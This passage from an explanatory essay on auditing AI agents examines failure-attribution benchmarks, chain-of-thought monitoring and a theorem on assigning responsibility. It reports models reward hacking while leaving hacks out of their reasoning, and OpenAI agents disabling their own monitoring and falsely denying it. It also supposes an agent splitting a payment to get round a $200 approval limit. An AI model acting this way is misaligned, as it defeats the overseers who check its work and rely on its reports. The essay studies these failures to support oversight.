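Even after this large improvement, accuracy with the keys is no better than chance. Guessing among four to six agents would succeed 17% to 25% of the time, which is about as good. The right comparison is stricter, because the failed projects came from a different dataset with its own teams. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* that random guessing names the right agent 29.1% of the time on that dataset's computer-generated teams, the main ones used in this test. The methods without keys scored close to zero because the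 stripped logs contained no names to choose from. An auditor who holds the keys also has a list of the agents, and could have done better by picking one at random.

Finding the cause of a failure is hard even with complete logs, where the same methods were right only 33% to 54% of the time. But the keyless scores for complete logs match, to two decimal places, those that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published for GPT-4o, whereas *When Only the Final Text Survives* names a small Llama model as the judge. If the scores came from different models, some of the drop between complete and stripped logs may be due to the change of model.

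The 82% to 87% result is more useful, but it has limits. Replacing personal details with placeholders hardly affected it, but translating the text into Chinese and back lowered it by more than five points. The researchers didn't test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the signal. The method also requires every agent to carry a key from the start, and MJ Rathbun's operator would have had no reason to install one. It might show which agent wrote the email telling the buyer about the refund, but the payment contains no prose to analyse.

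### Four objections

Nian and colleagues argue that monitoring dashboards, which show an agent's prompts and tool calls, can leave out approvals, the caller's identity and any protection against tampering. This is a fair criticism of many current products, although some engineers would say that the prompts and tool calls are all they need. A company could add the missing fields to its dashboard, so the disagreement is mostly about what to record.

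A second objection is that it's better to block harmful actions than to investigate them later. Auditable Agents answers that blocked actions still need an explanation, allowed actions need a trace, and human overrides need to be recorded. This answer is convincing because the runtime tool both blocks actions and writes the log. The log is also most valuable when the tool fails to block a harmful action.

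Better alignment, which means making models behave as people intend, may shrink the problem less than some expect. Nian and colleagues point out that many failures come from tools, outside services and human approvals. A changed date format in the order database could lead even a perfectly aligned agent to pay the wrong refund. And even when an agent behaves well, showing that it did takes a record. In the example of the ten refunds, every payment had approval, but the marketplace couldn't show it.

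The last objection is that auditing costs too much and intrudes too far. On cost, the timings answer the worry about slowing agents down, but they don't include the cost of reading the logs. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review its old runs. A record that a computer can check against a rule should be much cheaper to review than one that somebody has to interpret. (The paper doesn't take up a different objection, that a court can make someone pay without any audit.)

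### What privacy rules out

The paper offers much less on privacy, which it treats as a constraint on how operators collect and keep evidence. It suggests recording selectively, encrypting entries and removing personal details, but concedes that it hasn't established which of these methods would leave enough detail for an audit.

Keeping a full record of what an agent does can conflict with privacy law. In a refund log, for example, a complaint may include the buyer's address, what they bought and perhaps a medical reason for returning it. The runtime tool records the full content of each call, and one example in *AEGIS* is an email containing a customer's social security number and card number. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require organisations to keep only the personal data they need.

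Encryption can reduce the exposure. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of entries by default and lets the operator disclose them one at a time. In Figuera's scheme, the service encrypts each receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* keeps sensitive records private and publishes only their fingerprints. A fingerprint can still reveal a short value such as a phone number, because anyone can calculate the fingerprint of every possible number and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before calculating the fingerprint prevents this.

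An operator can also delete content without breaking the chain. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the operator clears the encrypted content of an old entry but keeps the entry and its fingerprint. An auditor can still confirm that the entry existed and that the chain is intact. But the proposition about missing fields applies to deleted fields too, so any rule that depends on the deleted content becomes undecidable.

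The marketplace could keep only the fields it needs to check its rules. For the approval rule, those are the amount, the time of payment, the time of approval and the supervisor's staff number. It could delete the buyer's message after a month without affecting the check. But that message may have persuaded the agent to pay, so a seller who complained later might find out whether anyone had approved the $900 but not why the agent sent it.

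## Experiments with full records: who caused a failure, and why

Suppose the marketplace keeps every message, tool call and approval, protects the log against tampering, and lets the seller's auditor read all of it. The auditor still has to work out which step led to the lost $900 and why the agent took that step. In experiments with complete logs, both people and models have struggled to find the step that caused the failure. A model's written reasoning may help explain an action, but it can leave out what influenced the model.

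### Finding the agent at fault

A company can divide a task among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools. When such a team fails, the engineers want to know which agent to fix. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When to test whether a language model could tell them. (Nian and colleagues later removed the agents' names from logs like these to test their hidden keys.)

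The dataset contains 184 logs of failures by 127 teams. A program assembled 126 of the teams, each for a single question, and their logs are at most 10 steps long. The remaining logs come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that engineers designed, with specialists for jobs such as browsing the web and reading files. Some of its logs run to 130 steps. All the teams were trying to answer practical questions that required looking things up.

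Three experts labelled each log with the agent and the step at fault, which took about 84 hours in total, or just under half an hour per log. If an agent had searched the web and found nothing, an expert had to visit the same sites to see whether the information was there. Even with the whole log, finding the fault was partly a matter of opinion. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and sometimes disagreed about the doubtful ones, so they discussed them until they reached a consensus.

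Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o and tried three methods:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model reads from the beginning, judges each step in turn, and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then splits that half, and continues until one step is left.

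They ran each method on both kinds of team, with and without telling the model the correct answer to the team's question. The table averages these four results.

| Method (GPT-4o, 2025) | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for naming the agent was right about half the time, but it did worse than random guessing at naming the step. The best method for naming the step was right one time in seven. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model needs the whole log to compare the agents, but that the log's length makes it hard to find one particular step.

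Some results were worse than the averages suggest. On the 126 short logs, when the model wasn't given the correct answer, all three methods were worse than guessing at naming the step. They scored 14% to 17%, and guessing scored 19%. The paper says that every method beat guessing at naming the agent, but in its own results for these logs, the step-by-step method scored 26% and guessing scored 29%. An auditor looking into the $900 refund would at least know that the payment was wrong, but in many disputes the two sides disagree about whether the outcome was wrong at all.

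All three methods did even worse on long logs, and almost never found the right step in Magentic-One runs of 93 to 130 steps. Long logs would be hard for the step-by-step method because it stops at the first step it flags. If a model wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and the real mistake is at step 50, it has only an 8% chance of getting that far.

Combining methods helped a little. When the model read the whole log to choose an agent and then checked only that agent's steps one at a time, it found the right step in 12.3% of Magentic-One's logs, compared with 7.9% for the step-by-step method alone. This took almost nine times as much text processing as reading the log once. Scores rose much more when near misses were counted as correct. The all-at-once method got within five steps of the right one 43% of the time, which could save a human investigator a lot of reading. Later benchmarks, such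 as *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), also report scores that count near misses.

The methods were also better at finding patterns than at judging single cases. Across Magentic-One's failures, all three methods attributed the most failures to the web-browsing agent, as did the experts. An engineer can use that result to decide which agent to improve, even if many individual verdicts are wrong, but a seller can't use it to find out what went wrong with one refund.

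These results are old for this field, and they come from a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. Two models built to reason at length, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, did no better overall in the same study. With the all-at-once method on Magentic-One's logs, o1 found the right step more often than GPT-4o (10% against 4%) but the right agent less often (41% against 54%). Researchers have since trained models specifically for this task. One of them, AgenTracer, learned from about 2,500 failures with the faulty step marked, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026).

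*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents EMFA, a method that models how an early mistake spreads to later steps. The paper reports that EMFA had the best step accuracy of the methods it compared, on both kinds of team in Who&When, and that it held up fairly well on longer logs. But every method was still markedly worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent.

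Part of that difference comes from how researchers score the answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent usually acts several times in a log, so a model can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. In a log where three agents each act ten times, a random guess has a one in three chance of naming the right agent and a one in thirty chance of naming the right step. An auditor may therefore blame the right agent for the wrong reason, such as blaming the marketplace's payment agent for a harmless email without noticing that the agent had ignored the approval rule.

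### What makes an error "decisive"

The experts were looking for what Zhang and colleagues call the decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In symbols, let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

Several mistakes in the same run can meet this condition. Suppose three agents handle the complaint about the $900. The intake agent copies down the wrong purchase date. The eligibility agent should check the date against the order database but doesn't. The payment agent should wait for a supervisor, who would have refused, but pays immediately. Correcting any one of these mistakes would have kept the money in the seller's account, so all three are decisive.

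Zhang and colleagues deal with this by choosing the earliest decisive error, which here is the intake agent's. A benchmark needs some rule like this so that each log has one right answer. But the earliest mistake isn't always the worst. The intake agent made an ordinary copying error, which the database check and the supervisor's approval were meant to catch, while the payment agent broke the marketplace's $200 rule. Someone deciding what to fix could sensibly start with the payment agent. This is another case of the problem of many hands, in which some of the contributors are software.

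The definition also depends on what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make the first mistake in almost any run decisive, however trivial. If the intake agent had first misspelled the buyer's name, we would correct the spelling and every later mistake, find that no refund went out, and count the misspelling as the decisive error. The experts evidently didn't apply the definition this way, because they were looking for the most serious mistakes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that seriousness can be subjective.

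Leaving the later mistakes in place causes a different problem. Suppose no supervisor is involved, the intake agent gets the date wrong, and the eligibility agent uses an old policy with no time limit on returns. Correcting only the date wouldn't stop the refund, because the old policy would still allow it, and correcting only the policy wouldn't stop it either, because the purchase would still look recent. So neither mistake is decisive, even though together they cost the seller $900.

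Papers that use the same 184 logs don't all describe the labels the same way. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* defines the decisive error as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure. This definition is looser, and both the wrong date and the old policy would meet it. The difference hardly matters for ranking methods, since all are scored against the same labels, but it would matter a great deal if a company used one of these tools to decide which supplier's agent was at fault.

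One way round the difficulty is to create failures whose cause is known. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failed runs. Its builders took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only those that then failed. This gives much firmer evidence of the cause than an expert's opinion does. But these failures are simpler than many real ones, because each began with a single planted mistake. Later agents may also have had a chance to catch the planted error. *DeFA* (2026), which tests a method on 300 of these runs, notes that some of them have more than one acceptable answer.

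*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead allows several steps to count as causes of a failure, and asks the model to explain what went wrong at each one and what the agent should have done. This is closer to what the seller wants to know. Explanations are harder to grade than a step number, so GPT-5.1 scored them from 1 to 10, partly on how well they matched human judgements. The ranking of the models stayed much the same when GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the scoring, which suggests that the choice of scorer has little effect on the ranking. However, all three could still be too generous to explanations that merely sound plausible.

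Even a correct verdict would identify only a piece of software. In the 126 teams the program assembled, every agent ran on GPT-4o, so "the agent at fault" was a role with its own instructions and tools. At the marketplace, somebody wrote the agents' instructions and decided to connect the team to sellers' accounts. The log would need to identify that person separately, through the delegation chain.

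### Reasons in the model's own words

The record of the refund may also contain the agent's reasoning. Many current models write out a "chain of thought" in which they work through a problem before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and answers.

In *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, researchers had GPT-4o look for cheating on coding tasks by a reasoning model in training. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. The reasoning often openly set out a plan to get round the task. If the refund agent wrote "the limit is $200, so I'll send five payments of $180", an auditor would have strong evidence that the agent had split the payment to avoid the limit.

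But a chain of thought records only part of what happens inside the model. The model does a large calculation to choose each word, and the words it has already written are only part of the input. The written reasoning can influence what the model does next while leaving out other influences. Researchers call the reasoning "faithful" if it includes every significant part of what led to the answer.

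For example, the refund agent might write that the buyer has a receipt and the item arrived broken. Both statements could be true even if the agent paid mainly because the buyer's emails were insistent. The auditor couldn't tell this from the text and would have to rerun the complaint in a calmer tone, which is possible only if the marketplace still has the same system.

Developers have known about this weakness for some time. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper co-written by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommends monitoring written reasoning alongside other safety methods. It also warns that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile, so developers should consider how their decisions affect it.

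### A penalty that reached the reasoning by accident

In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a small training run that shows how this can go wrong. Google said it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any model that Google released.

These shortcuts are known as reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model hacks the reward when it scores well without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. Penalising this makes sense, but if the penalty also depends on the model's reasoning, a shortcut mentioned there is more likely to be penalised than the same shortcut taken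 without comment. Training can then favour leaving out the mention, even if nobody, including the model, intends this.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives three figures for the run, in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Each measures something different:

| Change during training | What the percentage refers to |
|---|---|
| Fell by 61% | The frequency of terms related to hacking, compared with the start of training |
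| Rose by 26% | Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking, compared with the start of training |
| Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% | The share of all reward hacks that the model did not mention |

Only the last row gives a share of the hacks. Suppose the model hacked 100 times on a batch of tasks at the start of training, with about 11 of those hacks silent and the other 89 mentioned by the model. If hacking increased in line with the suspicious features, the same batch would produce 126 hacks at the end of training, 46 silent and 80 mentioned. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about 10%.

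That is a much smaller fall than 61%, so the 61% probably doesn't mean the model openly admitted to 61% fewer hacks. It may have discussed each hack more briefly or in vaguer words. A monitor that counted hacking terms would have shown a large improvement even though the model was apparently hacking more than before.

Google also looked at a comparable run after removing the reasoning from view, and discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though it comes from one small run and one comparison. The share of silent hacks is reported to a decimal place but is not known that precisely. Researchers can count a silent hack only if the solution shows signs of it, so they may have missed some. They may also have counted some honest solutions that looked suspicious.

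We can use the same figures to work out how much an auditor learns when the reasoning mentions no shortcut. Suppose that out of 1,000 solutions, 900 are honest and 100 are hacks, and that the model never mentions hacking when its solution is honest. At the start of Google's run, the reasoning would leave about 11 of those hacks unmentioned, so a solution with no mention of hacking would have a 1.2% chance of being a hack (11 out of 911). At the end, 36 would go unmentioned, and the chance would be 3.8% (36 out of 936). That is still below the 10% rate for all solutions, but about three times as high as at the start.

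Written reasoning is therefore stronger evidence of wrongdoing when it contains a plan than it is evidence of good conduct when it doesn't. An agent that writes down a plan to split a payment has probably given the auditor important information. If it writes down no such plan, it may not have had one, or its training may have made it less likely to mention one. The marketplace couldn't tell which from its own logs, because the training would have happened at another company. Google measured the effect by going back to one of its own earlier runs.

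### Do newer models reveal less?

A single run like Google's is enough to show that written reasoning isn't guaranteed to be informative. To learn whether it is becoming less informative from one generation to the next, researchers have to compare successive models.

There are reasons to expect a decline. According to OpenAI, researchers there and elsewhere worry that written reasoning could become less revealing as developers change their training methods and data, or simply keep scaling up their models. One possibility is that better pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and it supplies much of what the model knows. If so, developers would get more unwritten reasoning as a by-product of building better models, whether or not they want it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK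 AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, drew on interviews with 25 experts for a report on how well oversight will hold up as models become more capable, which it introduces in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

A model that can work without writing out its reasoning might still write it all out. OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model come closer to what an auditor needs to know, because they measure how much the reasoning reveals when the model has misbehaved. Astra's reasoning revealed less than that of earlier models, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The post predicts that monitoring will never be easier than it is now.

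Some evidence also suggests that the decline isn't steady or beyond anyone's control. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study that compares models of different sizes, found that longer chains of thought usually reveal more, so developers may be able to recover some information by letting a model reason for longer. Cheng notes that an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better at controlling what its written reasoning shows than any current model. Nobody noticed when it came out because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist. A commenter under the post called the model an outlier, which may be right, but it still doesn't fit the expectation that the ability will rise smoothly with each release.

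OpenAI's result for Astra fits a downward trend, but one company's comparison can't establish a trend across the industry. The trend may not matter much for the $900 refund, because deciding whether to pay a refund is easy enough that even an older model might have done it without writing down its real reasons.

UK AISI treats investigating incidents as part of oversight, along with testing models before release and monitoring them in use. Unfaithful reasoning is especially troublesome for an investigation because an investigator who arrives a month later has only what the model wrote at the time and whatever other systems recorded. By contrast, a monitor that reads the reasoning during a run can also hold up a suspicious payment while someone checks it.

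### Asking the agent what it did

An investigator could also ask the agent, but its answer may be false. In 2026, an OpenAI agent falsely denied having weakened the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports.

An agent's account of its own actions is new text that the model generates in reply to a question. The model may no longer have the relevant part of the conversation, as happened with the Claude Code bug that discarded older reasoning, but it can still produce a fluent answer. That answer may change if someone asks again in different words. By contrast, separate software creates a record when the action happens, so the payment company's receipt for $900 stays the same whatever the agent later says about the refund.

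A saved chain of thought has some of the qualities of each. The model writes it at the time, usually before acting, so a later dispute can't have influenced it. But it is still the model's own description. By storing the reasoning in a tamper-evident log, the marketplace can show that the agent produced those words at 2.14 p.m. and that nobody has edited them since, but not that they give the real reason for the payment.

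An auditor should therefore treat a line in the agent's reasoning such as "the supervisor has approved this" like any other approval the agent records itself, and check it against the supervisor's own system. The agent's motive might remain uncertain even after a hundred reruns, but the seller could still ask why the marketplace let an agent send $900 without checking for an approval, and the people who set it up should be able to answer.

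## The Accountability Horizon theorem: when responsibility cannot be fully assigned

Even if everyone who set up the refund agent answers the seller's questions, their answers may not account for the whole loss. In April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga published a proof that above a certain level of autonomy, which they call the Accountability Horizon, no division of responsibility among the people and agents involved can meet four reasonable-sounding conditions at once. If the proof applies to real systems, better logs and more careful investigators will not make such a division possible.

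### Agents and people in a loop

The proof uses a model of a group of people and AI agents who influence one another. An arrow runs from one member to another if the first member's output can affect what the second does, and a shared set of equations links everyone's actions to the outcome. Suppose the refund agent sends a supervisor a summary of each complaint, the supervisor comments, and the agent considers the comments when deciding whether to pay. Arrows then run both ways, so the two form a feedback loop. The theorem applies only if at least one loop is "mixed", meaning that it contains both a person and an AI agent.

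Each AI agent has four autonomy scores between 0 and 1:

- **Epistemic autonomy** is how far the agent's beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. An agent that reads an order database the supervisor never opens would score high.
- **Executive autonomy** is the probability that the agent does something its supervisor would have been unlikely to do.
- **Evaluative autonomy** is how far the agent's goals differ from the supervisor's.
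- **Social autonomy** is roughly the share of its communications that the agent starts itself.

The theorem uses only the first two. Their product is the agent's "compound autonomy", so an agent with an executive autonomy of 0.8 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.7 has a compound autonomy of 0.56. If there are several AI agents in mixed loops, the theorem uses the lowest compound autonomy among them, which the paper writes as Λ (lambda).

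Acting without supervision does not by itself give an agent executive autonomy in the sense used here. An agent that pays a thousand refunds overnight with nobody watching scores zero if the supervisor would have paid them all too.

### Four conditions and a threshold

The four conditions, or axioms, concern how to divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares:

1. Anyone with a share must have helped to cause the outcome.
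2. Nobody's share can exceed their foresight, which means the probability of the outcome given their own action and what they knew at the time.
3. At least one member must have a share above some fixed minimum.
4. The shares must add up to 100%.

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that autonomy limits foresight. According to their first lemma, no member of a mixed loop can foresee certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the second axiom, no member can then have a share above 1 − Λ either. In a loop of n members, the shares add up to at most

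n × (1 − Λ)

When Λ is above 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of members in the shortest mixed loop, this total is less than 1 and the fourth axiom cannot be satisfied. The table applies the formula to the agent with a compound autonomy of 0.56, whose loop members can each have a share of at most 0.44.

| Members of the loop | Threshold | Largest possible total when Λ = 0.56 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
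| 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | At least 12% is left over |
| 3 | 0.667 | 1.32 | The theorem rules nothing out |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.76 | The theorem rules nothing out |

Tibebu and Shemtaga work through several invented systems. In a hospital, a diagnostic model, a treatment recommender and a physician form a loop of three with a Λ of 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.667. A group of trading agents comes much closer, at 0.621. When they raise the traders' autonomy so that Λ reaches 0.7, 10% of the responsibility cannot be assigned to anyone.

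These totals include shares for the software. In the hospital, the physician's share can be at most 82.5%, so the two AI systems must be assigned at least 17.5% between them. If only people can be held responsible, as the standard view holds, then some responsibility in a loop with one person goes unassigned as soon as Λ is above zero. The supervisor in the refund loop could then bear at most 44%, leaving 56% unassigned instead of 12%. So even when a system is below the Accountability Horizon, there may be nobody to answer for much of what happens.

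### Checking the proof

The count is correct, and it produces the contradiction from the first, second and fourth axioms alone. But it depends on the earlier claims that autonomy limits foresight to 1 − Λ and that nobody outside the loop can share the responsibility, and neither claim is secure.

An agent can be independent of its supervisor and still quite predictable, so the argument about foresight is invalid. It doesn't follow from how little the members of a loop know about one another's beliefs and actions that none of them can give the outcome a high probability. Suppose an agent pays 90% of claims for late returns, although its supervisor would refuse them all, and its beliefs share almost nothing with the supervisor's. Its compound autonomy is then close to 0.9, and the lemma limits the supervisor's foresight to about 0.1. But a supervisor who has watched the agent pay 90 of the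 last 100 such claims can expect the next payment with 90% confidence.

A formula in the paper's appendix allows for this by limiting foresight to the outcome's usual probability plus an amount that depends on what the member knows. The paper then drops the usual probability from the final bound without explaining why.

Loops of two, which always consist of one person and one AI agent, raise a further problem. The lemma is supposed to limit the agent's foresight as well as the person's, on the grounds that an agent can't predict the autonomous part of other agents' behaviour. But a loop of two has no other AI agent, and the model has no autonomy score for people. The table's only impossible case therefore relies on a limit that the proof doesn't establish.

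The claim about outsiders is also doubtful. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that some outcomes depend only on the loop by assuming that changing an outsider's action leaves the loop's behaviour unchanged. That's false for anyone who provides input to the loop. In their hospital example, a resource allocator sits outside the mixed loop but exchanges signals with the treatment recommender inside it. At the marketplace, the employee who wrote the agent's instructions may never see a complaint, but different instructions could have stopped the $900 payment. AIhub's warning about deflecting responsibility applies here too, because the model leaves the people who decided on the agent's training, permissions and deployment outside the loop. If they can take a share of the responsibility, the count no longer shows that any is left unassigned.

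Tibebu and Shemtaga also say that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold, which would make the boundary sharp. But a maximum total of 1.32 doesn't guarantee that the members' actual foresight adds up to 1. If three members could each foresee the outcome with probability 0.2, their total would be only 0.6. To rule this out, they appeal to a legal test of causation, but that test concerns who contributed to an outcome, not how well they could predict it.

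The part of the theorem that survives is conditional. If nobody in a loop can foresee an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, nobody outside the loop affects the outcome, and nobody's responsibility may exceed their ability to foresee it, then a high enough Λ leaves some responsibility unassigned.

### Why longer loops have higher thresholds

Each extra member of a loop can take another share of up to 1 − Λ, so longer loops can absorb more responsibility. With ten members, the threshold is 0.9. (At one point the paper gets this backwards and says that smaller loops put fewer systems above the threshold. A lower threshold puts more systems above it.)

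The theorem is about whether shares of responsibility can add up to 100%, which is easier when more people and agents are involved. This is almost the opposite of the usual worry about many hands. If a hundred people and agents each have a 1% share of the responsibility for the lost $900, the shares add up to 100%, but the seller is no better off.

If the third axiom requires at least one member to have a share of at least 30%, a system fails once Λ is above 0.7, however long the loop. The combined threshold is the lower of 1 − 1/n and 1 minus the minimum share. A loop of four therefore has a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.75, and adding members doesn't change it.

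The model also has the odd implication that removing the human supervisor can make a system governable. Doing so removes the mixed loop, and Tibebu and Shemtaga consider systems without mixed loops governable at any level of autonomy. Their example is a sensible one, a government office where officials review everything the AI systems produce and send nothing back. But an agent that pays refunds with no human involvement has no mixed loop either, and people worry most about this kind of agent. The theorem therefore doesn't show that full autonomy makes accountability impossible.

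### Who could have stopped it?

Other formal work on responsibility starts from control instead of foresight. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, count someone as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, they could have prevented it whatever the others did. In their example, the US president must authorise a nuclear missile launch, and two officers standing 12 feet apart must then turn their keys at the same time. If the launch happens, all three are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. If the president doesn't authorise it, nobody is responsible for the missiles not being launched, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch alone.

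This kind of responsibility isn't divided into shares, so three people can each be responsible for the same launch. Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone can see what the others have already done, a decision process has no responsibility gaps if and only if every path includes a point where somebody could force either result. In their example, a dean who can either decide a question or hand it to a committee of three is responsible for whatever the committee decides. Likewise, a marketplace manager who could decide each refund personally but leaves it to the agent would be responsible for the $900, however autonomous the agent was and however little anyone could predict.

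The two approaches can produce sharply different results. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) finds no responsibility gap in games with two players, whereas Tibebu and Shemtaga's threshold is lowest for loops of two. The results don't contradict each other, because they depend on different definitions of responsibility.

The order of decisions can also affect whether anyone is responsible. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) describes three factories whose pollution kills fish. If they all choose simultaneously where to dump it, none is responsible, because none could have prevented the harm alone, but one sometimes is if they choose in turn. Similarly, a marketplace could have a person always make the final decision on large refunds, without changing how the agent forms its beliefs.

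Completeness can also mean something weaker than shares that add up to 100%. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees call a process complete if at least one person is always responsible for each feature of the outcome. They show that, under fairly general conditions, a process that no single person controls can be complete only if different people may be responsible for different features. In the refund case, one employee might answer for the missing date check and another for the missing approval, which the seller might find more useful than percentages.

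### The 3,000 simulated systems

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formula on 3,000 systems of five people and five agents, with random autonomy scores for the agents and random links between members. For each system, they calculated the shortfall, 1 − n × (1 − Λ). It was positive for every system with a mixed loop and a Λ above 1 − 1/n, and zero for every system below that threshold.

The result could hardly have been different, since "the shortfall is positive" and "Λ is above 1 − 1/n" are the same inequality rearranged. The simulation checks the program's arithmetic, but it doesn't test the lemma about foresight because it had no people trying to predict what an agent would do. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the experiments show internal consistency and are not evidence about deployed systems.

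Another experiment, on systems of three people and two agents with autonomy scores averaging about 0.83, has a puzzling result. When the minimum share was 1%, only 6.9% of the systems were above the threshold. But if each possible link appears independently half the time, as the description suggests, about 82% of such systems contain a mixed loop of two. Both agents have a compound autonomy above 0.5 about 74% of the time. So at least 60% of the systems should have been above the threshold. The program may have ignored loops of two, which would lower the figure a lot.

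### Could anyone measure Λ?

For a narrow job like refunds, a rough estimate of an agent's autonomy seems possible. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest estimating executive autonomy from past approvals and rejections, and epistemic autonomy by comparing the agent's predictions with a person's on the same events. The marketplace could give the agent and a supervisor 200 old complaints, ask both which claims were valid, and measure how closely their answers were related.

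The estimate would have to be quite precise. If each score could be off by 0.05, Tibebu and Shemtaga allow for an error of up to 0.1 in the product. With an estimate of 0.56, the true value could then be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.66, so a loop of two could be above or below its threshold of 0.5. They recommend treating such borderline systems as above the threshold.

They describe the threshold itself as immune to measurement error because it depends only on the length of the shortest loop. That assumes somebody has a complete map of who influences whom. If an engineer overlooks that the supervisor and the agent affect each other directly, the threshold might be 0.5 when everyone believes it is 0.667. For an agent like MJ Rathbun, which responded to strangers on GitHub and could rewrite its own instructions, the map would keep changing. It would also be hard to list the actions its operator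 would have approved.

The marketplace would need fairly good records to find out whether the theorem applied to it. Many operators couldn't begin to check, because their logs don't record approvals.

Better records can also help by lowering the agent's epistemic autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept this effect of transparency in their proof, but their summary obscures it by saying that transparency and auditing can't remove the impossibility at a fixed level of autonomy. If the supervisor starts reading the agent's notes before the agent pays a refund, and the agent's epistemic autonomy falls from 0.7 to 0.6, its compound autonomy falls from 0.56 to 0.48. A loop of two would then be below the threshold, although the agent could still pay refunds as freely as before. An audit a month later wouldn't have this effect, since it can't change what the supervisor knew at the time.

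### Is foresight the right limit?

The second axiom can bring the axioms into conflict even when one person acts alone, with no AI agent and no loop. If a driver takes a blind bend much too fast, with a 1% chance of hitting someone, and does hit someone, the axiom allows the driver to bear at most 1% of the responsibility. If nobody else contributed, the other 99% belongs to no one.

Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the axiom with Kant's principle that "ought implies can". But the driver could have slowed down and, like the engineer in Königs's example, is to blame for taking the risk. Similarly, a marketplace that gives an agent access to sellers' money can foresee that the agent will sometimes pay the wrong person, even if the marketplace can't predict which complaint the agent will get wrong.

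The law often drops the limit. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for harm it could not have foreseen. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for certain wrongs by its employees, whether or not it foresaw them. Under new EU rules on defective products, as EUbusiness describes them, victims can always claim compensation from a business within the EU. The rules choose that business by its role and don't require it to have predicted the harm. In such cases the theorem's contradiction doesn't arise, because its second axiom no longer holds.

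Completeness is also open to question, because some losses, like that of Matthias's Mars vehicle, are nobody's fault. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a weaker version in which the shares need only add up to some fraction γ (gamma), and the threshold becomes 1 − γ/n. If assigning 80% of the responsibility is enough, the threshold for a loop of two rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the agent with a compound autonomy of 0.56 passes. They argue that a lower standard would leave a gap in governance. That concern is reasonable for avoidable harm, but less so for a genuine accident.

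### Joint and several liability

Courts can also award a victim compensation without first dividing the blame. When several parties cause one indivisible harm, joint and several liability can make each of them liable for all of it. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* gives the example of two hunters who fire at a movement in the bushes and kill a person. Either shot would have been fatal, so each hunter is fully liable for the death. If one had wounded the victim's arm and the other a leg, each would be liable only for the wound he caused.

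Suppose the marketplace and the deployer of its agent were jointly and severally liable for the lost $900. The seller could collect the full amount from either of them, though only once, and the two could argue afterwards about who should bear the cost. Because each owes the full amount, the seller can be paid before anyone assigns shares of responsibility that add up to 100%. The law firm Kennedys notes that defendants in the United States are often surprised to be liable for a full judgment when their own responsibility seemed minor.

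Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine as evidence that the law has consistently rejected partial allocation, but some states allow it. According to White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability By State*, Alaska and Arizona make each defendant pay only in proportion to its own fault. If one defendant can't pay, the victim may not recover that share.

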